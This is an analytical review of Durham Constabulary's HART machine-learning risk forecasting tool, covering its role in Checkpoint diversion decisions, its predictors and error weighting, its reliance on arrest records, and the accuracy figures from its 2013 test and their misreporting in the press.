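# The Durham HART model: machine-learning risk forecasts and proportionality in English police custody decisions

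## Custody decisions in Durham and the part HART played

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, was a computer model that Durham Constabulary, the police force for County Durham and Darlington in north-east England, used from 2016 until 2020 or 2021. It forecast whether an arrested person would commit a new offence within the next two years. A high label meant a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, a moderate label meant a new offence but no serious one, and a low label meant no new offence. Criminologists at the University of Cambridge built the model by machine learning, in which a program derived the forecasting rules from the force's past records. HART was among the first models of this kind that a British police force put into operational use.

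HART's forecast helped decide who could avoid prosecution. People forecast as moderate risk could be considered for Checkpoint, a programme in which the police deferred prosecution and dropped it if the person kept to a four-month contract. HART also used personal information about everyone it scored, and human rights law allows the police to interfere with private life only when doing so is proportionate. Roughly, the interference must serve a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, go no further than necessary and strike a fair balance between the individual and the public. Whether a fallible forecast can meet that standard depends first on how the police used it.

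### The custody officer's decision

When police in England arrest someone and take them to a police station, a custody officer, normally a sergeant not involved in the investigation, becomes responsible for their detention. Section 37 of the main statute, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, requires the custody officer to determine whether there is enough evidence to charge the person. If there is not, the officer must release them unless further detention is necessary to secure evidence or obtain it by questioning. After a charge, section 38 requires release unless a listed ground for detention applies, such as a reasonable belief that the person would fail to appear in court. The Policing and Crime Act 2017 added a presumption that people released before charge should not be on bail, meaning they have no duty to return.

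The first period in custody can end in no further action, bail with or without conditions, remand in custody, an out-of-court disposal, or prosecution, which brings its own bail decision (Urwin, 2016). Sheena Urwin, who was Durham's head of criminal justice, set out these outcomes in her Cambridge master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*. She calls each arrest and detention that ends in such a decision a custody event. HART made a separate forecast for each event, so one person could receive several, and the label could change as the person grew older, moved house or acquired a longer record.

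An out-of-court disposal deals with an offence without a trial. The simplest is a caution, a formal warning that stays on record. A conditional caution adds conditions that the person must meet. Until April 2013 the Crown Prosecution Service, the national prosecuting body, decided which cases suited a conditional caution. The government then gave that decision to custody officers. *Checkpoint* (Weir, Kilili and colleagues, 2022) reports that the police also took on setting and managing the conditions.

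Custody officers had little help with the new task. Their standard aid was a gravity matrix, which scores the seriousness of the current offence but does not assess what the person may do next. Urwin argued for HART because of this gap. Officers were already judging future risk by instinct, and, as she told the UK Parliament's science and technology committee in December 2017, a different sergeant was on duty every shift. She hoped a common forecast would make their decisions more consistent.

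### Forecasts about places and forecasts about people

"Predictive policing" usually refers to software that forecasts where crime will happen. Oswald and Urwin's *Written evidence* to the same inquiry distinguished that use from linking intelligence and from assessing the risk of individuals. Their example of a place-based tool was PredPol, a commercial product that Kent's police used to pick out areas for attention, whereas HART assessed individuals.

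Kate Bowers, a crime scientist at University College London who gave evidence beside Urwin, explained that the risk to homes within about 400 metres of a burglary rises sharply for around two weeks, so police can use a model that forecasts where crime will happen to direct patrols or advice to the neighbours. When her group asked officers to name such short-lived hotspots, the officers were about 20% accurate. A wrong forecast about a place sends a patrol to a quiet street, whereas a wrong forecast about a person can deny that person a chance to avoid a criminal record.

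The two kinds of tool also tend to learn from different data. The committee's chair worried that heavy policing of an area would generate records that justified more policing there. Bowers replied that place models often use crimes reported by the public, which extra patrols distort less than they distort arrest figures. HART lacked that protection because it learned from Durham's custody records.

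### Who built it, and for what

Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist at Cambridge, built the model with the force. Lawrence Sherman, who led Cambridge's Jerry Lee Centre for Experimental Criminology, took part in its development, and Urwin led the work on Durham's side. The Monument Trust, a Sainsbury family charity, paid for the model. The University of Cambridge dates its installation to mid-2016. The training data covered about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, and most of the 34 pieces of information about each person concerned past offending.

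Largely the same people built, tested and defended HART. Barnes supervised the thesis in which Urwin first checked its accuracy. Both then wrote the best-known academic article about it, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), with two legal scholars. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools for criminal*, a legal critique of HART and two other tools, credit Urwin's thesis with making far more information about HART public than is usual for such systems. They also say they cannot understand why the 2018 article declared no potential conflict of interest.

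Cambridge described HART's purpose as triage. Sherman compared the few dangerous people to needles in a haystack, too rare for any one officer to learn to recognise. Durham was interested instead in the moderate group, in which the model placed just under half of all suspects. The force wanted to find these people and offer them an alternative to prosecution.

### Checkpoint

Checkpoint began in 2015, before HART was in place. According to Durham Constabulary's *Application for Goldstein Award*, the force's 2017 entry for a policing prize, the idea came from a conversation between two senior officers about what would happen to one officer's teenage son if police caught him with cannabis or in a drunken argument. Repeat offending was a more general reason. The force's records showed that about 42% of the people it dealt with committed another offence within six months, and almost 60% within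 two years. Its 16,000 arrests and 4,000 voluntary interviews a year involved only about 6,000 different people.

Durham Constabulary entered again in 2019, and its *Application for Goldstein Award* for that year sets out how the programme worked. After an arrest and interview, the custody officer first had to be satisfied that the case met the evidential test for a charge. The case then had to meet nine criteria for entry to the programme. The person had to be an adult living in County Durham or Darlington, with no current court order or bail. The offence had to be local, less than three months old and suitable for a magistrates' court, and it had to appear on an agreed list that ran from shoplifting and drug possession to assault occasioning actual bodily harm. There had to be an admission or sufficient evidence to charge, and the person had to score moderate on the forecasting model.

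The police needed enough evidence to charge a person before they could offer an alternative to prosecution. HART's label therefore affected whether the person got that offer, and was never part of the case against them. Yeung and Harkens object to the phrase "offender dangerousness" in Durham's documents because a person under arrest has not been convicted of the alleged offence.

Those who accepted met a "navigator", usually within 24 to 72 hours. The navigators came from drug and alcohol services, mental health work and local councils, and about a third had offended themselves and were recovering from drug misuse. The navigator assessed the person's circumstances, including housing, debt, addiction and health, and drew up a contract with up to five conditions. Every contract required the person not to reoffend and to take part in a restorative process if the victim wanted one. Other conditions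 could include sessions with support services, 18 to 36 hours of voluntary work or a GPS tag. The contract ran for four months because the police had six months to prosecute and needed time to prepare a file if the person broke it. People who completed the contract were not prosecuted and received no conviction.

The threat of prosecution was part of the design. In 2012, Sherman and Peter Neyroud, a former chief constable, had argued for holding a possible prosecution over offenders while helping them to stop offending. West Midlands Police had already tried this approach in an experiment called Operation Turning Point, which dealt with first-time entrants to the justice system, whereas Durham focused on people who kept returning to it.

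Urwin conceded to the MPs that restricting the offer to the moderate group left suitable people out. She said the limit applied only during the experiment, and that custody officers would be able to consider everyone afterwards. She also said officers sometimes put a person on the programme against the forecast, though she had no figures. People also joined the programme outside the trial. Of the 1,667 who had joined by March 2019, 530 were arrested people who came through the trial route, 686 were first-time offenders or had attended an interview voluntarily, and 451 came from domestic abuse cases.

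### What the evaluations found

Durham's first results came from the 541 people who joined in the opening phase, which ended in December 2015. Just over 10% failed the programme: 4.3% reoffended and 5.9% did not engage. The force compared the 4.3% with its earlier reoffending rate of 42%, but this proves very little because the 42% covers six months and a broad population, while the 4.3% covers a four-month contract and people who had volunteered under threat of prosecution. A 2019 article by Kevin Weir, Gillian Routledge and Stephanie Kilili covers this implementation phase, which came before any random allocation.

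The randomised trial is better evidence. From August 2016 to spring 2018 the force took people with a moderate label and assigned them by chance to Checkpoint or to ordinary treatment. Its 2019 prize entry reported on 356 of them. In the Checkpoint group 35% reoffended, against 48% in the control group, and 45% were arrested again, against 57%. Three things weaken these interim figures:

- The force counted the Checkpoint group "as delivered", by the treatment people received and not by the group to which chance had assigned them. If the people who dropped out were the likelier reoffenders, the result flatters the programme.
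- The entry describes the control group in one place as people who received ordinary out-of-court disposals and in another as people who went through the ordinary prosecution process.
- The counts beside the 48%, 111 people out of 222, make 50%.

Weir and colleagues later published results for all 521 people randomised in the trial, 165 more than the interim count. They found a 10.3% reduction in the share who reoffended, probably meaning percentage points, and a 30% reduction in the risk of reoffending. The difference between the groups was somewhat smaller than in the interim results. All five authors worked for Durham Constabulary, so the finding would be stronger evidence if an outside team had replicated it. Even so, most diversion schemes in England have not been tested in a randomised trial of several hundred people.

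The comparison is evidence for Checkpoint, not for HART. Because everyone in both arms had a moderate label, it cannot show whether people with high or low labels would have gained more or less from the programme. Nor can it show whether custody officers working without a forecast would have chosen equally suitable people. A trial of HART would have had to randomise the use of the forecast. Sherman described a similar approach to the BBC in 2017, in which officers would see the forecast in a random selection of cases.

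### The story that HART kept people in the cells

That interview also helped to shape the public's idea of HART. In May 2017 the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that the system would help officers decide whether to keep a suspect in custody. In November the BBC's *Police warned about using algorithms to decide who's locked up* repeated the claim. Urwin corrected it before the MPs a month later. She said that the forecast supported decisions about out-of-court disposals, and that the story had probably arisen because custody officers also make decisions about bail and detention. The parliamentary committee's 2018 report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, also describes HART as an aid in deciding who might be eligible for a deferred prosecution.

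Sherman himself had suggested to the BBC that HART could inform decisions on longer detention, bail before charge and remand after charge. In Cambridge's own publicity, Barnes introduced the tool with the case of a man caught with drugs at three in the morning, whom an officer must either bail or hold until Monday. The builders had wider uses in mind than the force adopted. There was also confusion about what HART did for high-risk people. Bowers, sitting beside Urwin, told the MPs that HART identified them and gave them extra support, when in fact a high-risk label made a person ineligible for Checkpoint through the trial.

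### How often Durham used it, and when

The scale of HART's use became public only in 2022, when the campaign group Fair Trials obtained figures under freedom of information law. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* reported 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people, or nearly two each. It gave 12,262 moderate labels, 7,111 low and 3,292 high, which add up to 22,665, or 400 more than the stated total. A single mistyped digit would explain the difference. On either total, about 54 or 55% of the labels were moderate, just under a third low and about 15% high. Durham was making about 16,000 arrests a year, so HART can have scored only around a third of arrests over four years.

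Fair Trials focuses on people labelled high risk and infers that they probably faced charges when they might have had rehabilitation. The eligibility rule also excluded people labelled low risk, so more than 10,000 assessments in total gave an ineligible label. The number of people who lost an offer as a result is unknown. Some would have failed another criterion, and some will have faced no further action. Durham has not released figures for how many of the people it assessed went on to Checkpoint or to court.

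The start date depends on what counts as use. Cambridge installed the tool in mid-2016. Urwin writes in her thesis that from 20 September that year the software made forecasts but hid them from custody officers, who entered their own predictions for comparison. She told the BBC in May 2017 that the forecasts had not yet affected decisions and would probably go live within two or three months. By December she was describing officers who went against them. However, the force also says that it used the moderate label to recruit people for the trial from August 2016. Both statements can be true if the software screened people for the trial without showing officers the label; otherwise one of them is wrong. Some accounts give a start in 2018, which fits neither statement. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, describes a two-year pilot, and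 the 2018 date may come from counting back from its end.

Thompson dates the end of HART's use to September 2020, after the research project had finished, while Fair Trials says that use continued until 2021. Police Oracle's *Police staff manager wins award for work on risk assessment tool* still described custody officers as using HART in August 2020, which is consistent with either date. September 2020 is more likely because it is a specific month given alongside the force's explanation for stopping, whereas 2021 may only be the end of the period the disclosure covered.

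According to both accounts, Durham stopped using the model because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing it to the standard that ethical and legal oversight required. Barnes had said from early on that such a model needs frequent retraining on recent data, since it cannot adjust by itself when, for example, the police begin to give hate crime a higher priority. Fair Trials pointed out that forces usually justify these tools as a way to save money and time.

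## How HART turned police records into a risk label

HART was built from about 104,000 custody events in the force's own records, which came from a system called Red Sigma, according to UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending*. For each event, Barnes had a description of the person on the day of the arrest and a record of the force's further arrests of that person over the next two years. The program looked for combinations of details that tended to come before each outcome. When officers later brought someone into custody, HART applied those combinations to that person's details and produced a label.

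Each event had its own two-year follow-up period. If police arrested a man in 2009 and again in 2010, he supplied two events, and the 2010 arrest counted both as the outcome of the 2009 event and as the start of a new one. People arrested repeatedly therefore influenced the rules more than people arrested once.

### The 34 predictors

Urwin lists the model's 34 predictors, or inputs, which fall into ten groups.

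| Group | Number | What the predictors record |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Age at the current arrest |
| Gender | 1 | Male or female |
| Present offence | 3 | Number of current offences; whether any is violent; whether any is a property offence |
| Offence history | 11 | Number of earlier offences of any kind, and of murder (including attempts), serious, violent, sexual, sex offender register, weapon, firearm, drug, drug distribution and property offences |
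| Age at first offence | 6 | Age at first offence of any kind, and at first violent, sexual, weapon, drug and property offence |
| Time since last offence | 7 | Years since the latest offence of any kind, and since the latest serious, violent, sexual, weapon, drug and property offence |
| Custody history | 2 | Number of earlier custody events; years since the latest |
| Intelligence | 1 | Number of intelligence reports about the person |
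| Postcode area | 1 | First half of the home postcode, for the 25 commonest areas |
| Mosaic code | 1 | Social type of the person's neighbourhood, from the 28 commonest in County Durham |

Of the 34 predictors, 24 concern past offending. The Mosaic code came from Experian, a credit reference agency that sorts British households and postcodes into social types for marketing. Ethnicity is not a predictor, although other predictors can carry information about it.

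If someone had no earlier violent offence, the file recorded the time since the last one as 100 years. A rule separating recent from old violence therefore sensibly groups them with people whose violence is long past. The intelligence predictor is more troubling because it counts the reports officers have filed about someone, whether or not they are true. In the 2013 data, people labelled low risk averaged fewer than two reports, those labelled moderate risk 47 and those labelled high risk 71.

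HART used little information about the current arrest. Durham's file counted current serious, sexual and weapon offences, but HART used only the number of alleged offences and two yes-or-no answers, so an arrest for common assault and an arrest for wounding produced the same input. HART also made its forecast when the person entered custody, before anyone had decided whether the evidence supported the allegation.

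In five of Urwin's nine case studies, police took no further action on the arrest that would have triggered the forecast. The cases came from the 2013 records: three people with a low label whom police later arrested for a serious offence, three with a high label whose records showed no later offence, and three with a high label whom police later arrested for a serious offence. Urwin drew two people from each group at random and picked the third to illustrate a point.

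### Records outside Durham's systems

HART used no data from other police forces, local agencies, the Police National Computer (which holds criminal records) or the Police National Database (which holds intelligence). A person with a long record in Newcastle or Leeds could therefore be assessed in Durham as if they had no criminal history.

Urwin's case 1, for example, was a 32-year-old man who lived outside the force area. He had a caution for criminal damage and a conviction for drink-driving, both from outside Durham, and the national intelligence database held six entries about domestic abuse or drugs. None of this was in the data HART used, so 454 of its 509 trees forecast no new offence. Police arrested him on suspicion of rape 87 days later. Urwin thought the missing records might have moved him up to moderate risk, but not to high.

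The national records also contain warning markers, such as "violent" or "suicidal", and five of the nine people had them. Oswald and colleagues cite this gap as one reason the model could only inform custody officers and never replace them, since officers can look up the national records themselves. That safeguard depends on officers checking them and being willing to depart from the label.

### How 509 trees produced one label

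A decision tree sorts people through a series of questions, such as whether the person is under 25, then whether they have more than ten earlier offences, then whether the latest was within a year. Each path ends in a small group of past events, and the tree forecasts the outcome that carries the most weight in that group. When building the tree, a program tries the available predictors at each branch and keeps the question that best separates the outcomes.

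One large tree is unreliable because it fits chance patterns in its data as well as real ones. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, explain this problem, called overfitting, with a spam filter. A combination of words may appear in junk mail by coincidence, and a filter that relies on it will fail on new messages. A random forest reduces the problem by building many trees, each from a random sample of events and a random selection of predictors. The trees then make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when the program combines their forecasts.

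Each of HART's 509 trees cast one vote for high, moderate or low, and the label with the most votes won, even if it had less than half of them. Oswald and colleagues put the number of decision points at more than 4.2 million, which is about 8,000 per tree. They say that the force could publish them all but that readers would need a huge amount of time to understand them. To explain a single label, someone would have to follow one person's path through all 509 trees.

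Barnes and a colleague had already used random forests to build a tool that also sorted people into high, moderate and low risk for Philadelphia's probation service. Barnes told the National Institute of Justice (2013), the research agency of the US Justice Department, that the method could handle many predictors and more than two outcomes, and could treat some errors as more serious than others.

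Trees can also capture patterns that a simple points score would miss. In the 2013 data, the average number of earlier offences rose from fewer than one for people labelled low to 20 for moderate and 32 for high. But people labelled moderate averaged more drug offences (1.2) than people labelled high (0.83). Urwin suggests that people addicted to drugs may offend often without being violent. A score that added points for every drug offence would push them towards high, whereas a tree can label the same record moderate.

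### Five forecasts from the case studies

The votes in Urwin's case studies show how the trees' forecasts became a label.

| Case | Age | Information in Durham's records | High | Moderate | Low | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 24 | 20 earlier offences, 16 custody events | 414 | 87 | 8 | High |
| 8 | 35 | 54 earlier offences, 37 custody events | 279 | 217 | 13 | High |
| 2 | 34 | 5 earlier offences, 4 custody events | 115 | 196 | 198 | Low |
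| 3 | 17 | No earlier offences | 114 | 78 | 317 | Low |
| 1 | 32 | No earlier offences | 18 | 37 | 454 | Low |

The man in case 9 was under arrest for an assault, of which he was later convicted. His first recorded offence was at 17. Four of his 20 earlier offences were violent and 12 were property offences, and the force held 22 intelligence reports on him. The high-risk label won by 327 votes. The serious offence, a murder of which he was convicted, came 545 days after the forecast.

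His 414 high votes are 81% of the total, but that does not mean he had an 81% chance of committing a serious offence. The figure is a share of the model's trees, not of similar people who went on to offend, and Durham had set the model to lean towards high labels. The votes also don't show which details about him mattered. The man in case 8 had more than twice as many earlier offences and custody events, yet he received 135 fewer high votes. He was 11 years older and had gone five years without an arrest before 2010, either of which might explain the difference.

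In case 2, police arrested a man for drink-driving and later took no further action. He first came into the records at 19 and had gone almost a decade without an arrest. His five offences included two violent and two property offences. Low beat moderate by 198 votes to 196. If two trees had switched from low to moderate, his label would have changed, and so would his eligibility for Checkpoint under Durham's later rules. Although 311 of the 509 trees forecast a new offence, they split between moderate and high, so the final forecast was no offence.

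Urwin accepts that this was not a confident forecast, but she says officers receive one of three risk groups. An officer who saw only the word "low" could not distinguish this man from the man in case 1, whose "low" forecast had a margin of 417 votes.

Cases 1 and 3 show how HART assessed people with no offence history or intelligence reports. A 32-year-old man under arrest for common assault received 18 high votes, and a 17-year-old under arrest for theft received 114. The difference must come from age, the current allegation and where they lived, and probably mainly from age. The BBC reported Urwin's explanation that people with no offending history were less likely to get a high label, which fits both results. Even so, more than a fifth of the trees forecast that a 17-year-old on his first arrest would commit a serious offence.

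### The out-of-bag estimate

Researchers can estimate a random forest's accuracy from the data used to build it. The sample for each tree leaves out some of the events, usually about a third, which are "out of bag" for that tree. Each event is out of bag for roughly 170 of HART's 509 trees, and only those trees vote on its label. The program then compares the winning label with what happened to the person. The results for the 2008 to 2012 data, as percentages of all custody events, were as follows.

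| | Serious offence followed | Lesser offence followed | No offence followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High label | 8.12 | 6.80 | 1.80 | 16.72 |
| Moderate label | 2.25 | 34.09 | 12.19 | 48.53 |
| Low label | 0.82 | 7.65 | 26.28 | 34.75 |
| Total | 11.18 | 48.54 | 40.27 | 100 |

The correct forecasts, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, add up to 68.5%. Labelling everyone moderate would have been right 48.5% of the time.

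The out-of-bag estimate is better than testing each tree on its own training data, but it probably overstates the model's accuracy. All the events come from the same five years, so it cannot show what happens when crime or policing changes. Repeated arrests may also be a problem. Unless Barnes kept each person's events together, a tree could be trained on a man's 2010 arrest and tested on his 2011 arrest, when his record was nearly the same. Scantamburlo and colleagues say that a reliable test needs enough data, no overlap with the training data, and future cases that arise in the same way as the test cases. The out-of-bag method cannot guarantee that future cases will arise in the same way. When Urwin ran the 2013 events through the model, overall accuracy fell to 62.8%.

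### How Durham weighted the errors

In the table above, the figures above the diagonal are cautious errors, where the forecast was too high, and those below it are dangerous errors, where the forecast was too low. A program built only to maximize the number of correct labels will underpredict a rare outcome, because it can be right most of the time without ever forecasting it. Urwin cites a 2009 American study of people on probation and parole in which logistic regression, a standard statistical method, missed 99.7% of those who went on to commit or attempt murder.

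Builders deal with this by making some errors count for more. One way, which Scantamburlo and colleagues describe, is to make the rare outcome more common in the data than it really is. Suppose 100 past events end up in the same group in a tree, and 10 led to a serious offence, 50 to a lesser one and 40 to none. If every event counts once, the tree votes moderate. If each serious event counts six times, the serious events count as 60 and the tree votes high, although 90 of the 100 events did not lead to a serious offence.

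The arithmetic is simplest with only two labels. Let *p* be the chance of a serious offence, and let *r* be the number of cautious errors the force would accept to avoid one dangerous error. A high label is then the better choice whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*). If the two errors are equally bad, *r* is 1 and the threshold is a half. The threshold falls to a third if *r* is 2 and to a quarter if *r* is 3. The label therefore depends partly on how the force weighs the two errors, so a different force could attach a different label to the same person with the same record.

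Senior members of the Durham force helped choose the cost ratios before Barnes built the model. Oswald and colleagues call this a policy choice and report that it produced roughly two cautious errors for each dangerous one. The out-of-bag figures are consistent with this, with cautious errors in 20.8% of events and dangerous errors in 10.7%. The ratio was three to one between moderate and high but only 1.6 to one between low and moderate. As a result, HART gave a high label in 16.7% of events, although a serious offence followed only 11.2%, and about half of the high labels were wrong. Urwin's table of cost ratios gives these resulting error ratios, not the weights used to build the model.

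HART weighted errors unequally to protect the public. For Urwin, the worst error was giving a low label to someone who went on to commit a serious offence, because it left a member of the public as a victim. A mistaken high label, in her account, wasted resources on intensive police attention for someone who did not need it. She presents the ability to weigh errors as unique to random forests and a main reason for choosing them, but other methods can do this too. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that many classifiers compare a score with a cut-off, and moving the cut-off also exchanges one kind of error for the other.

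Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, a review by academics and police, describe HART's weighting as a value judgement that wrongly restricting a harmless person was less bad than wrongly releasing a dangerous one. They argue that the right balance between these errors depends on the decision. Many false alarms may be acceptable when they lead to extra protection for a possible victim of domestic abuse, but not when they lead to detention before trial.

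Durham's use of HART resembled neither example, and the chosen weights fitted it badly. They suit a scale on which each higher label brings more restriction, but only the middle label, moderate, opened the way to Checkpoint. A cautious error that moved someone from low to moderate therefore gave that person a chance of avoiding prosecution, while one that moved someone from moderate to high took that chance away. Strong caution at the boundary between moderate and high made sense if the force mainly wanted to keep potentially violent people off the programme, but it disadvantaged people labelled high who would have done nothing serious.

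### Arrests as the measure of reoffending

Yeung and Harkens list choosing the "ground truth", the data that stand for what really happened, as the first step in building such a tool. HART's ground truth was the force's record of later arrests. This is clear from Urwin's account of the custody officers who made their own forecasts for comparison. They were asked whether the person would "be arrested for a new offence in the Durham force area" within two years. They were also asked whether any such offence would be serious, with murder, attempted murder, grievous bodily harm, robbery, sexual offences and firearms offences given as examples. Yeung and Harkens define serious offences as those involving violence, which is not quite right, because Durham did not treat every assault as serious.

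An arrest requires reasonable suspicion, which is far less than the proof that a conviction needs. The three people in Urwin's sample with a low label and a later "serious offence" show the difference:

- In case 1, the police took no further action on the rape allegation.
- In case 2, prosecutors charged the man with arson with intent to endanger life and wounding with intent, and a court found him not guilty.
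- In case 3, the police took no further action on allegations of sexual offences against a child in the teenager's family.

All three count as HART's worst kind of error. But if the verdict in case 2 was right, the record shows no new offence by that man within the two years, and his low-risk label was correct.

The successful forecasts have the same weakness. In cases 7 and 8, the high-risk label counted as correct because the person was arrested for robbery, but the police took no further action in either case. Of the six people whose records showed a serious offence, only the murderer in case 9 was convicted of it, and Urwin had picked his case deliberately. None of the four she drew at random was convicted of the serious offence that determined the outcome. Four cases are far too few to estimate a conviction rate for the 104,000 events behind the model, but they show that "committed a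 serious offence" is a misleading description of the outcome.

The best argument for counting arrests is that police often drop cases for lack of evidence, so a decision to take no further action does not show that the person was innocent. Many real offences never end in a conviction, and some trials would finish after the two-year window had closed. Probation services in England and Wales nevertheless use a stricter measure. Their Offender Group Reconviction Score predicts proven reoffending within one and two years, according to *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022). It applies to people who already have a conviction, whereas HART scored people who might never face a charge.

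Arrest records also leave offences out. In case 4, HART labelled a 21-year-old man high risk, but the test counted him as having committed no offence afterwards. He had accepted a caution for criminal damage, but he did not appear in the custody data because he had gone to the police station voluntarily. Urwin concluded that his true outcome was moderate. Arrests by other forces were missing too. Prison creates another gap, because nobody can observe what a prisoner would have done outside. Scantamburlo and colleagues suppose that the data covered only people whose later behaviour was observable, such as those on bail. Urwin, however, describes the 2013 file as the whole population of custody events and lists remand in custody among the decisions. Unless Barnes adjusted for time in prison, some people would have counted as low risk because they were locked up.

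HART also used unproven allegations as inputs. The man in case 5 had 14 earlier offences on file, one of them recorded as murder because police had once arrested him on suspicion of attempted murder. They had taken no further action on any of his arrests from 2009 onwards. HART labelled him high risk, with 264 votes for high and 213 for moderate, and police did not arrest him again in the next two years. Urwin adds that intelligence records suggested he might still be committing domestic abuse, so the official outcome of "no offence" may be wrong too.

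Urwin defends the approach by arguing that a forecasting model has to reflect the real outcomes of the criminal justice system, including any biases in them, and that the model will change if practice does. But arrests depend on police decisions as well as on offending. Fair Trials points out that retraining the model on arrests could produce the self-reinforcing policing that worried the parliamentary committee's chair. Kent and colleagues conclude that such a tool's accuracy measures how well it predicts what the police record, which can differ from what people do.

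They add that good tools can reduce the problem, particularly when predicting violent crime. This applies more to HART's high label than to its moderate one. Victims usually report robberies and woundings, whereas arrests for drug possession or drunkenness depend heavily on where officers are and what they choose to pursue. The moderate label, which decided who could enter Checkpoint, covered these lesser offences.

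## The 2013 test of HART's accuracy

The first estimate of HART's accuracy came from the same records that trained it. To test the model on new arrests, Urwin ran it on all 14,882 custody events that Durham recorded in 2013. She then compared each label with the force's record of that person's arrests over the next 24 months. She could not use a later year because the follow-up for some 2014 arrests would not end until December 2016, the month she submitted her thesis. HART did not exist in 2013, so its labels could not have affected how officers treated people, as they could once the model was in use.

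The test used data that were new to the model, but it was not fully independent. Urwin worked for the force, and Barnes, who had designed HART, supervised her thesis. Barnes's code prepared both the training data and the 2013 records. That keeps the two sets comparable, but any offences the code misclassified would be wrong in both, and the test would not reveal the error.

Oswald and colleagues nevertheless call the 2013 test an independent validation study, as does the University of Cambridge. Kent and colleagues urge police forces to commission tests from outsiders, partly because studies often report inflated performance when an author has a financial interest in the tool. Urwin and Barnes had a professional stake in HART, whether or not they had a financial one. Urwin did report the complete results, including the unfavourable ones, so anyone can check her calculations.

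### The labels against the outcomes

The table below gives the results. Urwin reported a percentage for every cell but a count for only three, so the other counts are calculated from her percentages. The counts are of custody events, not people, and "offence" again means a later arrest by Durham's police.

| | Serious offence followed | Lesser offence followed | No offence followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
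| High label | 931 (6.26%) | 1,489 (10.01%) | 332 (2.23%) | 2,752 (18.49%) |
| Moderate label | 726 (4.88%) | 4,841 (32.53%) | 2,016 (13.55%) | 7,583 (50.95%) |
| Low label | 108 (0.73%) | 865 (5.81%) | 3,574 (24.02%) | 4,547 (30.55%) |
| Total | 1,765 (11.86%) | 7,195 (48.35%) | 5,922 (39.79%) | 14,882 |

HART's label was right for 9,346 events, or 62.8%, compared with the 68.5% that Barnes had estimated from the training data. Oswald and colleagues call the drop modest, but it is more useful to compare HART with labelling every person moderate, which would have been right for 48.35% of events in 2013. HART beat that method by 20 percentage points on the training data and by a little over 14 in 2013, so it lost more than a quarter of its advantage.

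The loss was greatest for serious offences.

| Measure | Training data, 2008–2012 | Test data, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Detection rate, serious offence | 72.6% | 52.7% |
| Detection rate, lesser offence | 70.2% | 67.3% |
| Detection rate, no offence | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Precision of the high label | 48.5% | 33.8% |
| Precision of the moderate label | 70.2% | 63.8% |
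| Precision of the low label | 75.6% | 78.6% |

A serious offence followed 1,765 custody events, and HART had labelled 931 of those high risk. This detection rate of just over half was lower than the nearly three-quarters that the training data had suggested. HART gave 2,752 high labels in all, so its precision, the share of high labels that were right, was about one in three.

The high label was still informative. A serious offence followed 11.9% of all events, so people with a high label were nearly three times as likely as the average arrested person to be arrested for one, down from more than four times on the training data. The model also gave a high label to about 14% of the people who were not later arrested for a serious offence.

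Only the precision of the low label improved, from 75.6% to 78.6%. This may be partly because HART gave the label less often, to 30.6% of events instead of 34.8%.

### "98%" and "88%"

In May 2017 the BBC reported different figures, saying that HART's low-risk forecasts had been accurate 98% of the time and its high-risk forecasts 88% of the time. The Independent's *Durham Police to use AI to predict future crimes of suspects* repeated both numbers. They match figures in Urwin's table of errors, but neither is the share of forecasts that proved correct.

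A serious offence followed 108 of the 4,547 low labels, or 2.4%, and the 98% figure is the remaining 97.6%, rounded. But a low label was a forecast of no new offence at all, and police arrested another 865 of the people labelled low for something less serious, so 78.6% of the low labels were correct.

The 88% is the share of the 2,752 high labels that were followed by any new offence. No new offence followed 332 of them (12.1%), which leaves 87.9%, but that includes 1,489 followed only by a lesser offence. A high label was a forecast of a serious offence, so a later arrest for shoplifting did not make it right. A reader of the BBC's report would have concluded that nearly nine in ten of the people HART called high risk went on to commit a serious offence, when the true figure was one in three.

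Specialists also repeated the figures. *Using AI to Predict Criminal Offending*, an Oxford ethics blog post by Pugh and Douglas, took them from media reports. The post cites a review of existing tools, which found that typically more than half of the people rated high risk did not offend, while about 9% of those rated low risk did. An 88% success rate for high labels would have been far better than those tools achieved. By HART's own definition, about two-thirds of its high labels were wrong, which is much closer to the review's findings. The comparison is loose because the tools in the review covered other groups of people and other outcomes.

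Both percentages should also be compared with a baseline. In 2013, no serious offence followed 88.1% of all custody events, so calling 4,547 randomly chosen arrested people low risk would have been about 88% accurate, in the same sense that HART was 98% accurate. Some new offence followed 60.2% of all events, which is the baseline for HART's 88%.

Urwin used the 98% figure more carefully than the newspapers did, but she still overstated what it showed. She wrote that if officers followed the forecasts, the force could be "98% sure" that the worst case would not happen. That is fair for one person labelled low risk, but over a whole year the worst case happened 108 times, about twice a week.

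A serious offence followed 1,765 of the events. HART had labelled 108 of these (6%) low risk and 726 (41%) moderate risk. The 98% figure leaves out the 726 labelled moderate.

### Whether the errors were the right ones

HART's designers defended it by the kind of errors it avoided rather than by its overall accuracy. Barnes told the University of Cambridge that the real power of machine learning was in deciding which errors to avoid, and that HART was 98% accurate at avoiding the most dangerous one. In principle this is a good argument, because a force might sensibly accept a less accurate model that made fewer of the errors it feared most.

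On this view, HART passed its test. Urwin notes that although accuracy fell, the share of low-risk forecasts followed by a serious offence stayed at 2.4%. She concludes that the model had become more cautious, which kept the worst error rare.

The results support her on the low label but not on the high label. Moderate labels followed by a serious offence rose from 2.25% of all events to 4.88%, an increase of 117%. (Urwin reports an increase of 53.89% because she divided the rise by the new figure instead of the old one.) The serious offences that HART missed, under either a low or a moderate label, rose from 3.1% of events to 5.6%. High labels followed by no serious offence also rose, from 8.6% to 12.2%.

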